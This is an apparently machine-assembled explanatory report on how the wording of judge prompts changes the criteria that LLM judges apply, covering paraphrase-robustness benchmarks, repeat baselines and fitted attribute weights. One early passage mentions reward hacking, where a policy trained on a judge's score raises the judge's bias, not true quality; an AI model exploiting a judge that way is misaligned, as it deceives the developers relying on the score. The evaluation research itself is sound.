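# How prompt wording and context change the criteria that LLM judges apply

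## What it means for a judge's criteria to depend on the prompt

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a piece of text, usually the output of another language model, and returns a verdict or a score. Researchers and companies use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because ordinary software is bad at measuring qualities like clarity or helpfulness. The rest of the judge's input is called the judge prompt. It includes the instructions, the rubric, the score scale and any surrounding context. The rubric is the written criteria and, if there is a scale, the description of each score level. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming problems, describes a judge as a function that takes a task, one or more responses and an instruction, and returns a judgment.

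The judge's output is usually short. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or marks it pass or fail. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and pointwise judging with work that needs an absolute standard, such as grading students.

Judges' verdicts affect how models are ranked, deployed and trained. Leaderboards such as Arena-Hard use them to rank chat models. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes safety tests in which a judge reads the record of an AI agent's actions alongside a written policy and returns "safe" or "unsafe", and developers base model rankings and deployment decisions on the result. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward that the model learns to increase. *Reproducing,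 Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that score as true quality plus bias plus noise, so training can raise the bias instead of the quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and got substantially different results from changing the judge alone.

### Stated and effective criteria

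The stated criteria are the ones written in the judge prompt. The effective criteria are whatever affects the judge's verdicts, and an observer has to infer them from its behaviour. The two can differ even when the judge follows its instructions as well as possible, because most instructions leave something open. For example, a sample prompt in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a rating from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", but does not specify how much clarity makes up for how much inaccuracy.

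*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the winner depends on how the judge weights the rubric's criteria. A user asks how to get to campus. One response names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most twelve words. The rubric has four criteria, and each response meets two of them. If the criteria about options and cost carry 0.35 each and the other two carry 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. The rubric gives no reason to prefer either set of weights, so a judge that picks a winner has added its own trade-off.

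Judges can also break a rule that the prompt states explicitly. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models exact tables showing which answer was better on each of five criteria. The prompt told the judge to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on at least one criterion, and it expressly forbade deciding by the number of criteria won. All six models handled every clear case correctly. On the 1,345 conflicting pairs, however, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. All 577 choices that stayed the same when the answers swapped places went to the answer that won more criteria, as the forbidden rule would have decided.

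These models ran without extended reasoning. In a later test with reasoning on, three configurations broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, so better rule-following can close this gap, but it cannot make up for a trade-off that the rubric omits. When the same researchers left the trade-off unspecified and showed full responses, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner without stating the extra premise in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

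### A simple model of a verdict

Suppose a text has several attributes, such as accuracy and brevity, and write aₖ for how much of attribute k it has. Under judge prompt p, the judge gives each attribute a weight wₖ(p) and adds up:

score = Σ wₖ(p) × aₖ

The text passes if its score exceeds a threshold t(p), where p is the prompt. The weights and the threshold may change with the prompt even if the text stays the same.

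In this invented example, two answers have the following attribute scores on a five-point scale. Two versions of a judge prompt are meant to ask for the same judgment, but they lead the judge to weight the attributes differently.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Score with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

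A wins under the first prompt and B under the second, even though both prompts may list the same criteria. A smaller shift in the weights would also be enough. With the weight on clarity fixed at 0.2, the winner changes once the weight on accuracy drops below 0.65. Changing the weights can reverse a verdict only when each answer is better on some attribute, which is also when an evaluator most needs the judge. An answer that is better on every attribute wins under any positive weights.

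The sum describes a judge's behaviour, not the computation inside the language model. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which fitted weights of this kind to the choices of 21 judges, states this explicitly. Its fitted sums described the judges' behaviour fairly well, predicting about 82% of their choices.

### What a prompt can change

A prompt can change how a judge interprets an attribute. Under one wording, "accurate" might mean free of false statements, while under another it might also mean complete. If the second reading lowers A's accuracy from 5 to 4, A's score under the first set of weights falls to 3.6 and B wins, even though the weights are the same. A judge can also read a criterion more narrowly than its author intended. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The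 judges responded noticeably more to edits that made a claim cover more situations than to edits that made it more emphatic, although both are ways of overclaiming.

A prompt can also change how much weight a judge gives each attribute without changing its reading of which response has more of that attribute. Cao and colleagues have the best evidence that weights can differ while readings agree, although they compared different judges, not different prompts. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed an average of 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. On one pair of home-workout answers, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner. All 19 found the same response more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found the other one more insightful, but they differed over how much those qualities mattered. Readings vary too, since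 judges with different winners agreed only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, which is often the most important attribute.

Some systems have the judge check each criterion separately, then use a formula in software to combine the results. This makes the weights visible but doesn't solve the problem of choosing them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that equal weights, the usual default, let several minor points of style together outweigh factual correctness.

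The threshold determines how strict a judge is. Training gives a model a default threshold, which according to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) rarely matches the one a deployment needs. Prompt design can change it. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the true answer supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. Yet detailed prompts cut leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. At that accuracy a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 items, so the shift involves only a handful of answers per judge, but it shows that accuracy alone can hide a change in strictness.

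Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise, measures separately how well a detector distinguishes good cases from bad and how much evidence it requires before it rejects a case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to models that oversee other models' recommendations. In that literature, "criterion" means the rejection threshold, whereas in this report it means a quality that counts towards the verdict.

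Finally, a prompt can change the number a judge gives to the same impression. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for toxicity ratings on several scales and converted them all to a range of 1 to 7. On average, judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences 0.31 points more toxic than human raters did, probably because the judges treat zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. The effect shrank when longer prompts explained what each score meant.

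Of these four, changes in how a criterion is interpreted or weighted are changes in the criteria themselves, because they can alter which of two answers ranks higher. Raising the threshold on the overall score fails more texts but doesn't change their order. Assigning different numbers to the same impressions changes only the reported scores, as long as higher impressions still get higher numbers.

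The division is less clear in practice. Suppose the judge in the invented example passes or fails each criterion separately and someone counts the passes. With a pass mark of 4, B passes all three criteria and A passes one. Raising the pass mark to 5 leaves each with one pass, so greater strictness alone removes B's lead. Rounding can also remove a lead, since 4.3 and 4.1 both become 4 on a whole-number scale. Anyone who uses a judge as a gate, for instance to block unsafe outputs, cares more about the threshold than the order. For these reasons, the term "conditional criterion" covers all of these changes except pure reporting. It means an effective criterion whose meaning, weight or threshold depends on a feature of the prompt or context that was not meant to matter.

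### What does not count as a conditional criterion

A judge may return different verdicts on the same text even when the prompt is identical, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. A difference between two prompt wordings can be attributed to the wording only if the verdicts agree less often than the repeat baseline, which is how often the judge agrees with itself on an identical prompt.

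In one case from Weng and colleagues, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, but the judge labelled its behaviour "unsafe" on every repeat. The researchers then moved an exception clause to the front of the policy without changing its content. The exception was irrelevant to the case, yet the verdict became "safe". Chance is a poor explanation for the change, because the original verdict had held through every repeat. The new verdict also happened to be more sensible, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have counted the change as an improvement.

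Some criteria are conditional by design. A rubric may require an answer to recommend seeing a doctor, but only if the question is medical. A judge that enforces this rule for a question about chest pain and ignores it for one about bicycle repair is applying the rubric correctly. The same is true when a judge responds to a deliberate change in strictness. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks but used wording such as "should avoid" in place of "must not". Across five judges, this flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges were right to respond, because the policy had really changed. A judge that never changed its verdicts would look perfectly stable but be useless, which Chen and colleagues compare to a thermometer stuck at one reading.

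Whether it is a fault for a judge's criteria to change with the prompt depends on what the evaluation's author intended. Chen and colleagues point out that rewriting a passage in a more formal register should not change a verdict on the strength of its claims but may well change a verdict on its tone. The same is true of changes to the prompt. The sentence "The reader is a child" should not affect a check of arithmetic, but it is a legitimate part of the standard in a check of clarity. If the evaluation's author has not written down which features should matter, there may be no fact about whether the judge has gone wrong.

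Some researchers doubt that comparing a judge across prompts makes sense. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a second template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and concluded that "the judge" is the pair of model and prompt. The second template also asked for step-by-step evaluation, so more than the phrasing had changed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) holds that a judge prompt with a reordered rubric or a new framing is in effect a new measuring instrument and needs its own tests.

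That seems right as a rule for validation, since a check on one prompt does not automatically carry over to another. But the problem remains, because people seldom read results as specific to one prompt. They take a leaderboard's ranking as a fact about the models, and if an equally reasonable wording of the same rubric would have swapped two models, they have learned less than the ranking suggests.

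### A sensitive model is not a sensitive judge

Much of the research on prompt sensitivity concerns models taking tests rather than models acting as judges. Rewording a test question may change a model's accuracy. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that a large part of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Common scoring methods look for an answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. A correct answer in unexpected words can then count as wrong, and a new prompt template makes unexpected words more likely.

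They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark, and scored the answers both by conventional rules and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and reported whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Model rankings also varied less across templates under the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order. Each row compares the same models under both scoring methods.

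| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last row supports their diagnosis, because the conventional scorer for MATH already recognised equivalent expressions and did as well as the judge. The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no conventional scorer available. Human graders also checked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all twelve templates by one model. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tested models therefore still have some real sensitivity to the template, at least on hard material.

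Hua and colleagues varied the prompts of the tested models but gave the judge essentially one prompt, with small adjustments for each benchmark, so their results don't measure the judge's own sensitivity to wording. They tried a second judge model on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results, but did not try a second wording of the judge's prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) respond that Hua and colleagues compare ways of scoring a model, and that how much the scorer depends on the wording of its own prompt has yet to be measured. Weng and colleagues account for the original warning by counting only the flips that exceed the judge's variation on an identical prompt.

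The judge in that study also had an unusually easy task. Deciding whether an answer matches a reference involves more or less one attribute, so a prompt can do little to change how attributes are weighted. A judge of helpfulness or safety often has no reference answer and must balance several attributes. Even in the easy setting, low variation across the tested models' templates would not prove that the judge is stable. A stricter judge prompt could lower all twelve of a model's accuracy figures by the same amount without changing their standard deviation.

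## Testing whether a reworded instruction changes the verdict

To test whether a judge's verdicts depend on wording, an evaluator writes instructions that ask for the same decision in different words, gives the judge the same texts under each one, and counts how often the verdict changes. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls the property under test "paraphrastic robustness". The evaluator sends each prompt twice, compares agreement across wordings with agreement across repeats, and computes confidence intervals by resampling the items.

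JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, applies this procedure to 25 judges. They withdrew the first version because of serious faults and rebuilt the benchmark from human-labelled datasets, so results from the first version are no longer valid. The rebuilt version has 880 items in four tasks.

| Task | Items | What the judge decides | Source of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 | Whether a statement is correct, yes or no | TruthfulQA |
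| Coherence | 250 | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | SummEval |
| Relevance | 250 | Which of two passages better answers a query | TREC-COVID |
| Preference | 130 | Which of two responses is better | MT-Bench |

### Writing the variants

One pair of factuality instructions in JudgeSense reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". To check some of what makes such a pair usable, JudgeSense's automated audit confirms that both versions offer the same answers, that YES means the same thing in both, that each uses the vocabulary of its task, and that the two are not near-duplicates.

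Software can't easily check whether two instructions mean the same thing. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare rewritten safety policies with the original on six points: how strong the obligation is, which behaviour the policy covers, which exceptions it allows, who has to justify an action, what the verdict should be when the evidence is unclear, and how severe an action must be to count as unsafe. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. About 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed on the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

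The six points catch differences that a quick reading would miss. Suppose a policy prohibits an agent from sharing private information without verified authorization. One rewrite first says that the agent acts appropriately when it verifies authorization, then mentions the violation. This order can change which verdict the policy favours when the evidence is weak, so Weng and colleagues excluded this kind of rewrite from the equivalent set. But one of their examples of an equivalent rewrite replaces "authorization" with "consent", which has a different meaning in some cases, since a court order may authorize a disclosure that nobody consented to. Even a careful check will probably miss a few such cases.

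Writing variants by hand is slow, but a language model can help. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) includes one prompt for generating paraphrases with the same intent, numbers and constraints, and another for rejecting any candidate that adds or omits a requirement. Filtering this way takes little effort, but the filtering model may fail to detect the same differences as the model that wrote the paraphrases, so a person should still read the ones that pass.

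The versions should differ only in wording. If only one version asks for step-by-step evaluation, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, or if one version reverses the score scale, the test also measures the effect of that change.

### Keeping the text fixed and repeating the prompt

JudgeSense keeps the judged text identical, character for character, under both wordings. Each item goes to the judge four times, twice with wording A and twice with wording B. For the two pairwise tasks, JudgeSense also presents every item in both answer orders.

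Each task has five wordings, which make ten possible pairs, and each item appears under only one pair. This is enough to measure the average effect of rewording, but not to identify the most stable wording, because different wordings were applied to different items. An evaluator with one judge and a handful of variants can avoid this limit by running every variant on every item.

The repeats are necessary even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with the temperature fixed at zero and the model version pinned. When she reran the same default setup, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, which is the repeat baseline.

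The overall score moved by only about one point in that rerun because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. An evaluator therefore has to compare verdicts item by item. When Yorke changed the criteria to prioritize accuracy, the overall score again barely moved, but the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns.

Subtracting the repeat baseline can also reverse which judge appears more sensitive to rewording. In the study by Weng and colleagues, equivalent rewrites changed about 7.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and about 4.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Repeating the same prompt changed 6.8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 0.7% of Claude Haiku's. Subtracting these baselines leaves 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 points for Claude Haiku, and only Claude Haiku's difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

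### The score and its baseline

Bellibatlu and colleagues call their measure the Judge Sensitivity Score, or JSS. It is the share of items on which the judge returns the same verdict under both wordings. They compute the same share for repeats of an identical prompt and take the difference:

ΔJSS = JSS across wordings − JSS across repeats

A negative difference means that rewording the instruction lowers agreement more than repeating it does. Neither term uses the correct answers, so a judge that is wrong in the same way every time gets a perfect score, and accuracy has to be tested separately.

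The coherence task results for the judges Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and deepseek-v4-flash show why the second term matters. The published results list Llama 3.1 8B as llama3-8b.

| | llama3-8b | deepseek-v4-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across wordings | 0.668 | 0.616 |
| Agreement across repeats | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| ΔJSS | −0.332 | −0.054 |
| 95% interval | −0.392 to −0.272 | −0.116 to 0.008 |

In the first row, llama3-8b changed its rating on 83 of the 250 summaries and deepseek-v4-flash on a similar number, 96. The changes by llama3-8b come from the wording, because it gave the same rating every time it saw an identical prompt. But deepseek-v4-flash changed its rating on a third of the identical repeats, so most of its 96 changes might have happened without any rewording.

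It would be a mistake to conclude that wording hardly affects the DeepSeek model. Noise makes ΔJSS smaller, and a little algebra shows by how much. Suppose that on some item the judge returns verdict k with probability pₖ under wording A and qₖ under wording B. Two runs of A then agree with probability Σpₖ², two runs of B with probability Σqₖ², and one run of each with probability Σpₖqₖ. If both wordings are repeated and the two repeat rates averaged, the expected difference is

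Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

If a judge always answers YES under wording A and NO under wording B, it agrees with itself 0% of the time across wordings and 100% of the time across repeats of the same wording. The first rate minus the second is −1, the largest possible effect. If coin flips replace a random half of its answers, the judge answers YES 75% of the time under A and 25% under B. It then agrees with itself 37.5% of the time across wordings and 62.5% across repeats, a difference of −0.25. The wording still decides every answer that isn't a coin flip, but the measured effect is a quarter as large.

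A small difference above a low baseline could therefore mean that wording has little effect on the judge, or that noise conceals a large effect. The researchers ran a second DeepSeek V4 Flash entry through another provider, and it scored 0.628 across wordings and 0.630 across repeats on the same task. Its difference of −0.002 alone would make it the steadiest coherence judge in the study, but it changed its rating on 37% of the summaries.

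For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues report but do not interpret any result with a repeat agreement below 0.90. This excludes both DeepSeek results and 9 of the other 96 scored combinations of judge and task. They chose the cut-off after discarding a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. Without the cut-off, the average loss would be slightly smaller on coherence (0.158 instead of 0.181) and slightly larger on relevance (0.039 instead of 0.034).

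The cut-off is arguably too strict for large losses. Noise pulls the difference towards zero, so a clear loss is still evidence that rewording changes the verdict even when repeat agreement is low, and it probably underestimates the effect. For example, Qwen3 8B lost 0.168 on coherence with a repeat agreement of 0.728, and the interval around that loss is far from zero.

The baseline also depends on how the judge is run. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection and inside an agent harness, which is software that lets a model work through tasks on its own. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 with the direct connection to 0.684 in the harness, and the measured loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. The judge was less reliable in the harness, although the smaller loss alone would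 suggest an improvement. An evaluator should run the test in the setup that the judge will actually use, and always report the baseline alongside the loss.

### Intervals and sample size

The result depends partly on which items are in the test set. The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate this uncertainty. A program draws items at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the original size, then computes ΔJSS on that set. JudgeSense does this 2,000 times and takes its 95% intervals from the spread of the results.

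The program has to draw whole items with all their verdicts. A pairwise item in JudgeSense has verdicts from two answer orders and from repeats, and these tend to be correlated because they concern the same text. Drawing them separately would treat them as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

Items can also be related to one another. The 250 relevance items come from only 50 topics, and the 250 coherence items from 92 documents. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis by drawing whole topics and documents, and none of their conclusions changed. Conclusions might change with a less varied test set, such as one built from a few long conversations.

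Weng and colleagues calculated how many items such a test needs. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts on identical prompts, an evaluator needs about 185 items to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra 5 percentage points of changes from rewording, and about 477 to detect an extra 3. JudgeSense has at most 250 items per task. In 36 of its 87 interpretable results, the measured effect was too small to detect reliably with that number of items, so those results provide very little evidence about whether the judge is stable.

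### What rewording costs

Bellibatlu and colleagues averaged ΔJSS over the judges whose results were interpretable. The table gives these averages as losses, without the minus sign. The researchers had decided that a loss below 0.02, or two verdicts in a hundred, was too small to matter in practice, and they tested whether each average loss exceeded that threshold.

| Task | Judges | Average loss | Standard error, clustered by vendor | p-value against 0.02 | Clears the threshold |
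|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.0076 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.0416 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.1055 | No |

The preference result narrowly misses significance. It would be significant as a single test, but the researchers ran four tests and applied Holm's correction, which requires the third-smallest p-value to be below 0.025.

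The test needs a nonzero threshold. By the formula above, the expected difference is negative whenever two wordings give even slightly different probabilities, so any judge would fail a test against zero with enough data. The choice of 0.02 is open to dispute, however. The researchers set it after seeing the first judge's results, and they note that only coherence would clear a threshold of 0.05.

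Clustering by vendor treats judges from the same developer as related evidence. The 25 judges come from eight developers, and seven of the judges are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so they may all be sensitive to a phrase for the same reason. When the researchers treated the judges as independent, the standard errors were 1.4 to 1.6 times smaller and all four tasks cleared the threshold. With clustering, preference and relevance did not, so a practically important loss on those two tasks remains possible but unproven.

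Coherence stands out partly because it has five possible scores, which gives a rating more ways to change. Most of the changes were by a single point. When the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, coherence's average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest loss of the four, but only about a third more than factuality's.

The number of possible answers also affects how to interpret the small losses. If a rewording makes a judge less confident in a YES without changing the answer, the test records perfect agreement. The low figure for relevance may mean that rewording has little effect on judges when they choose between two passages, or that a two-way choice hides most of the effect.

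The loss also varies widely between judges. Among the interpretable coherence results, it ranges from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for llama3-8b. Size doesn't reliably predict stability, at least within the Qwen3 family, where the 14-billion-parameter model lost less on relevance than either the 8-billion or the 32-billion one. The benchmark includes no OpenAI models, and most of its judges are small or medium-sized, so it can't show how the largest models behave. Weng and colleagues did test one large OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol, and found no flips beyond its repeat baseline under equivalent rewrites.

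### How such a test goes wrong

In the first version of JudgeSense, one factuality instruction asked whether a response had errors and told the judge to answer NO if it was accurate. The other instructions used YES for accurate statements. A judge that understood both wordings and answered correctly each time therefore appeared to contradict itself. Every judge flipped its answers at almost the same rate, which pointed to a fault in the test because judges differ in most respects.

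That version also always put the correct answer first in its pairwise tasks, so a judge that ignored the content and always answered "A" would have scored perfectly on both accuracy and stability. Presenting each pair in both orders lowers such a judge's accuracy to 50%, but its JSS stays at 1 because its answers still never change with the wording. The rebuilt version therefore also checks how each judge's verdicts are distributed, and none of the 25 judges came close to always giving the same answer.

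A third mistake was to treat related models as independent. The first version used three judges from a single vendor, which agreed closely because they were related, and concluded that the choice of task matters more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the variation between judges was about as large as the variation between tasks, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the claim. An evaluator who tests three versions of the same model should expect the same problem.

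Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new errors. At one stage, the program that assigned instruction pairs to items was synchronized with the one that alternated correct and incorrect statements, so the answer could be predicted from the instruction pair. The researchers found this by checking how well a rule that ignored the meaning of the text would score. This check takes little effort for anyone who builds a test set.

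Missing verdicts can also distort the result. JudgeSense counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, because the judge did respond, but leaves out items that the judge refused to assess. On the relevance task, which uses medical texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the requests, and 22.4% of its remaining answers were unreadable. The unreadable share was 32.7% under one wording and 12.2% under the other, so its ΔJSS of −0.158 mostly reflects formatting rather than how it judges relevance. Weng and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini 3 Flash, whose excess flip rate was 7.6% without the unreadable answers and 26.6% with each of them counted as a flip. When the two figures differ this much, an evaluator should report both.

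### Whether the instructions really were equivalent

JudgeSense has only forty instruction pairs, ten for each task, and its main unresolved weakness is that nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each pair call for the same judgment. If they differ in meaning, a judge that follows both correctly will look unstable. The researchers had language models check the pairs, and the models agreed unanimously, but the researchers disregard this result because the models had been given the code that generated the pairs and the tests for equivalence.

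The researchers published all twenty instructions, so readers can compare the wordings themselves. The five coherence instructions look very close in meaning. Each asks for a coherence rating and describes 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, so a difference in meaning seems unlikely to explain the loss of 0.181 there. The preference instructions are less clearly equivalent, since they ask for the "better" response, the "stronger" one, or the one "of higher quality", and a forceful but careless answer might count as stronger without being better. The factuality instructions are somewhere in between. One tells the judge to "fact-check" the statement, which may invite more suspicion than asking whether it is accurate.

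The instructions also differ in ways that have little to do with meaning. Reading difficulty varies by up to 3.7 school grades within a pair, and in the relevance task the query comes near the start of some instructions and almost halfway through others. These differences are legitimate in a wording test, but they make it harder to tell which part of the rewording caused a verdict to change.

The results from Weng and colleagues make it less likely that JudgeSense only measured differences in meaning. Their rewrites had passed the six-point check by three people, and still changed more verdicts than repeats did for three of the four small judges, by 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Their task was different, though, so the results are stronger evidence that the effect exists than for the sizes reported in JudgeSense. An evaluator with one judge and five variants can easily do such a check by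 asking two or three colleagues to read the variants side by side and say whether any text should get a different verdict under one than under another.

### What the changed verdicts leave open

Even a well-run test establishes only that the wording changed the verdicts. Llama3-8b's ΔJSS of −0.332 doesn't show whether the rewording changed how the judge interpreted "coherence", how it weighted the parts of coherence, how strict it was, or only which number it assigned to the same assessment.

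If nearly all the ratings fall when one wording replaces another, the judge is more likely to have become stricter or to be using the scale differently than to have changed its criteria. If some ratings rise and others fall, the judge may be interpreting "coherence" differently or giving its parts different weights. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to vary the qualities of the judged texts as well as the wording of the prompt.

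## Finding out which criteria the judge is weighing

An evaluator can infer a judge's effective criteria by comparing its verdicts with the qualities of the texts. If the judge keeps choosing the shorter of two equally accurate answers, brevity affects its verdicts, whether or not the rubric mentions it. The evaluator can collect many texts that differ in several qualities and estimate how much each one affects the verdict, or edit a single quality of a text and see whether the verdict changes. Asking the judge to explain itself would be quicker, but the reasons it writes are not necessarily what determined the verdict.

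### Fitting weights to verdicts

The statistical method needs two kinds of judgment on each pair of answers. The judge chooses the better answer overall, under the judge prompt that the evaluator wants to study. In separate calls, it also reports which answer has more of each attribute, such as accuracy or brevity. Write dₖ = 1 if answer A has more of attribute k, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gives no clear reading. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two outcomes, then finds the weights that best predict the overall choices:

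probability of choosing A = σ(b + Σ wₖ × dₖ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 2 gives 88%. The intercept b captures any constant lean towards A, such as one caused by A always coming first. In pointwise judging, the attribute scores of a single text replace the comparisons. The judge is then equally likely to pass or fail a text whose weighted scores add up to −b, so −b acts as its threshold.

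With two attributes, an evaluator can work out the weights by hand. In this invented example, the evaluator has 400 pairs of answers and a judge that favours neither position. In 200 pairs, one answer is both more accurate and briefer, so the two weights add up. In the other 200, one answer is more accurate and the other is briefer, so the weights oppose each other. For each group, p is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the more accurate answer. The log odds of p, ln(p / (1 − p)), reverse the function σ, so they equal the sum of the two weights in the first group and the accuracy weight minus the brevity weight in the second.

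| | Chose the answer that was better on both | Chose the more accurate answer in a conflict | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 190 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Wording 1, repeated | 189 of 200 | 156 of 200 | 2.05 | 0.79 |
| Wording 2 | 190 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.67 | 1.27 |

In the first row, the log odds are 2.94 and 1.39. Half their sum is the weight on accuracy, and half their difference is the weight on brevity. Repeating wording 1 changes the weights by about 0.1 at most, while switching to wording 2 changes both by about 0.5. Accuracy has almost three times as much weight as brevity under wording 1, but only about a third more under wording 2. The change is visible only where the two criteria conflict, so it would not show up in a test set with few such cases.

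The size of the weights also depends on how noisy the judge is. Suppose wording 2 had only made the judge more erratic, halving both weights. The shares would fall from 95% and 80% to 81% and 67%, even though accuracy would count for as much relative to brevity as before. An evaluator should therefore compare relative weights, for example by dividing each weight by the average size of the weights in the same fit.

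### Do judges really weigh the same qualities differently?

Cao and colleagues used this method on 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets, with 21 judges and 87 attributes. Each judge compared each pair on each attribute in both answer orders, which took 182.7 million calls. A comparison counted only if it favored the same response in both orders.

The researchers found that judges agree on 85.9% of attribute comparisons even when they choose different winners, but this figure depends heavily on this filter. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a usable reading in only 22% of the comparisons. When the researchers used a single reading without the filter, agreement fell to 69.5%. The judges made their overall choices only once, in one order, so no similar filter could remove unstable overall choices. The result is good evidence that judges assess clear differences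 alike, but much weaker evidence about subtle ones.

There is better evidence that the weights differ. The researchers used the majority reading of each attribute for every judge and refitted the weights to each judge's own choices. The refitted weights predicted those choices about as well as before (0.820 accuracy, compared with 0.822). But the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.575, even though the readings were now identical.

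Estimation error explains little of the difference between judges' weights. Weights fitted to separate halves of the same judge's data agreed closely, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. The researchers also simulated judges that shared one set of weights but kept their own attribute readings. Weights fitted to the simulated choices had an average correlation of 0.944, compared with 0.609 for the real judges' weights fitted the same way. Some of the differences would matter to a user. Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on a correct final answer, while Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy than on correctness.

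The study compares judges and datasets, not prompt wordings, so it can't show how much rewording a prompt changes the weights. But an accidental difference in prompts suggests that the prompt may affect them. Mistral-Small-24B made its overall choices with an additional default system prompt, and it was the only one of 19 judges whose largest positive weight was on formatting. The researchers say the extra prompt may contribute to its differences from the other judges, but their data can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

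### Changing the weights directly

Once evaluators have separate readings for each attribute, they can use software to combine them with any weights they choose. Cao and colleagues call this reweighting. They kept each judge's readings and fitted new weights to the reference labels in each dataset, such as human preferences. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

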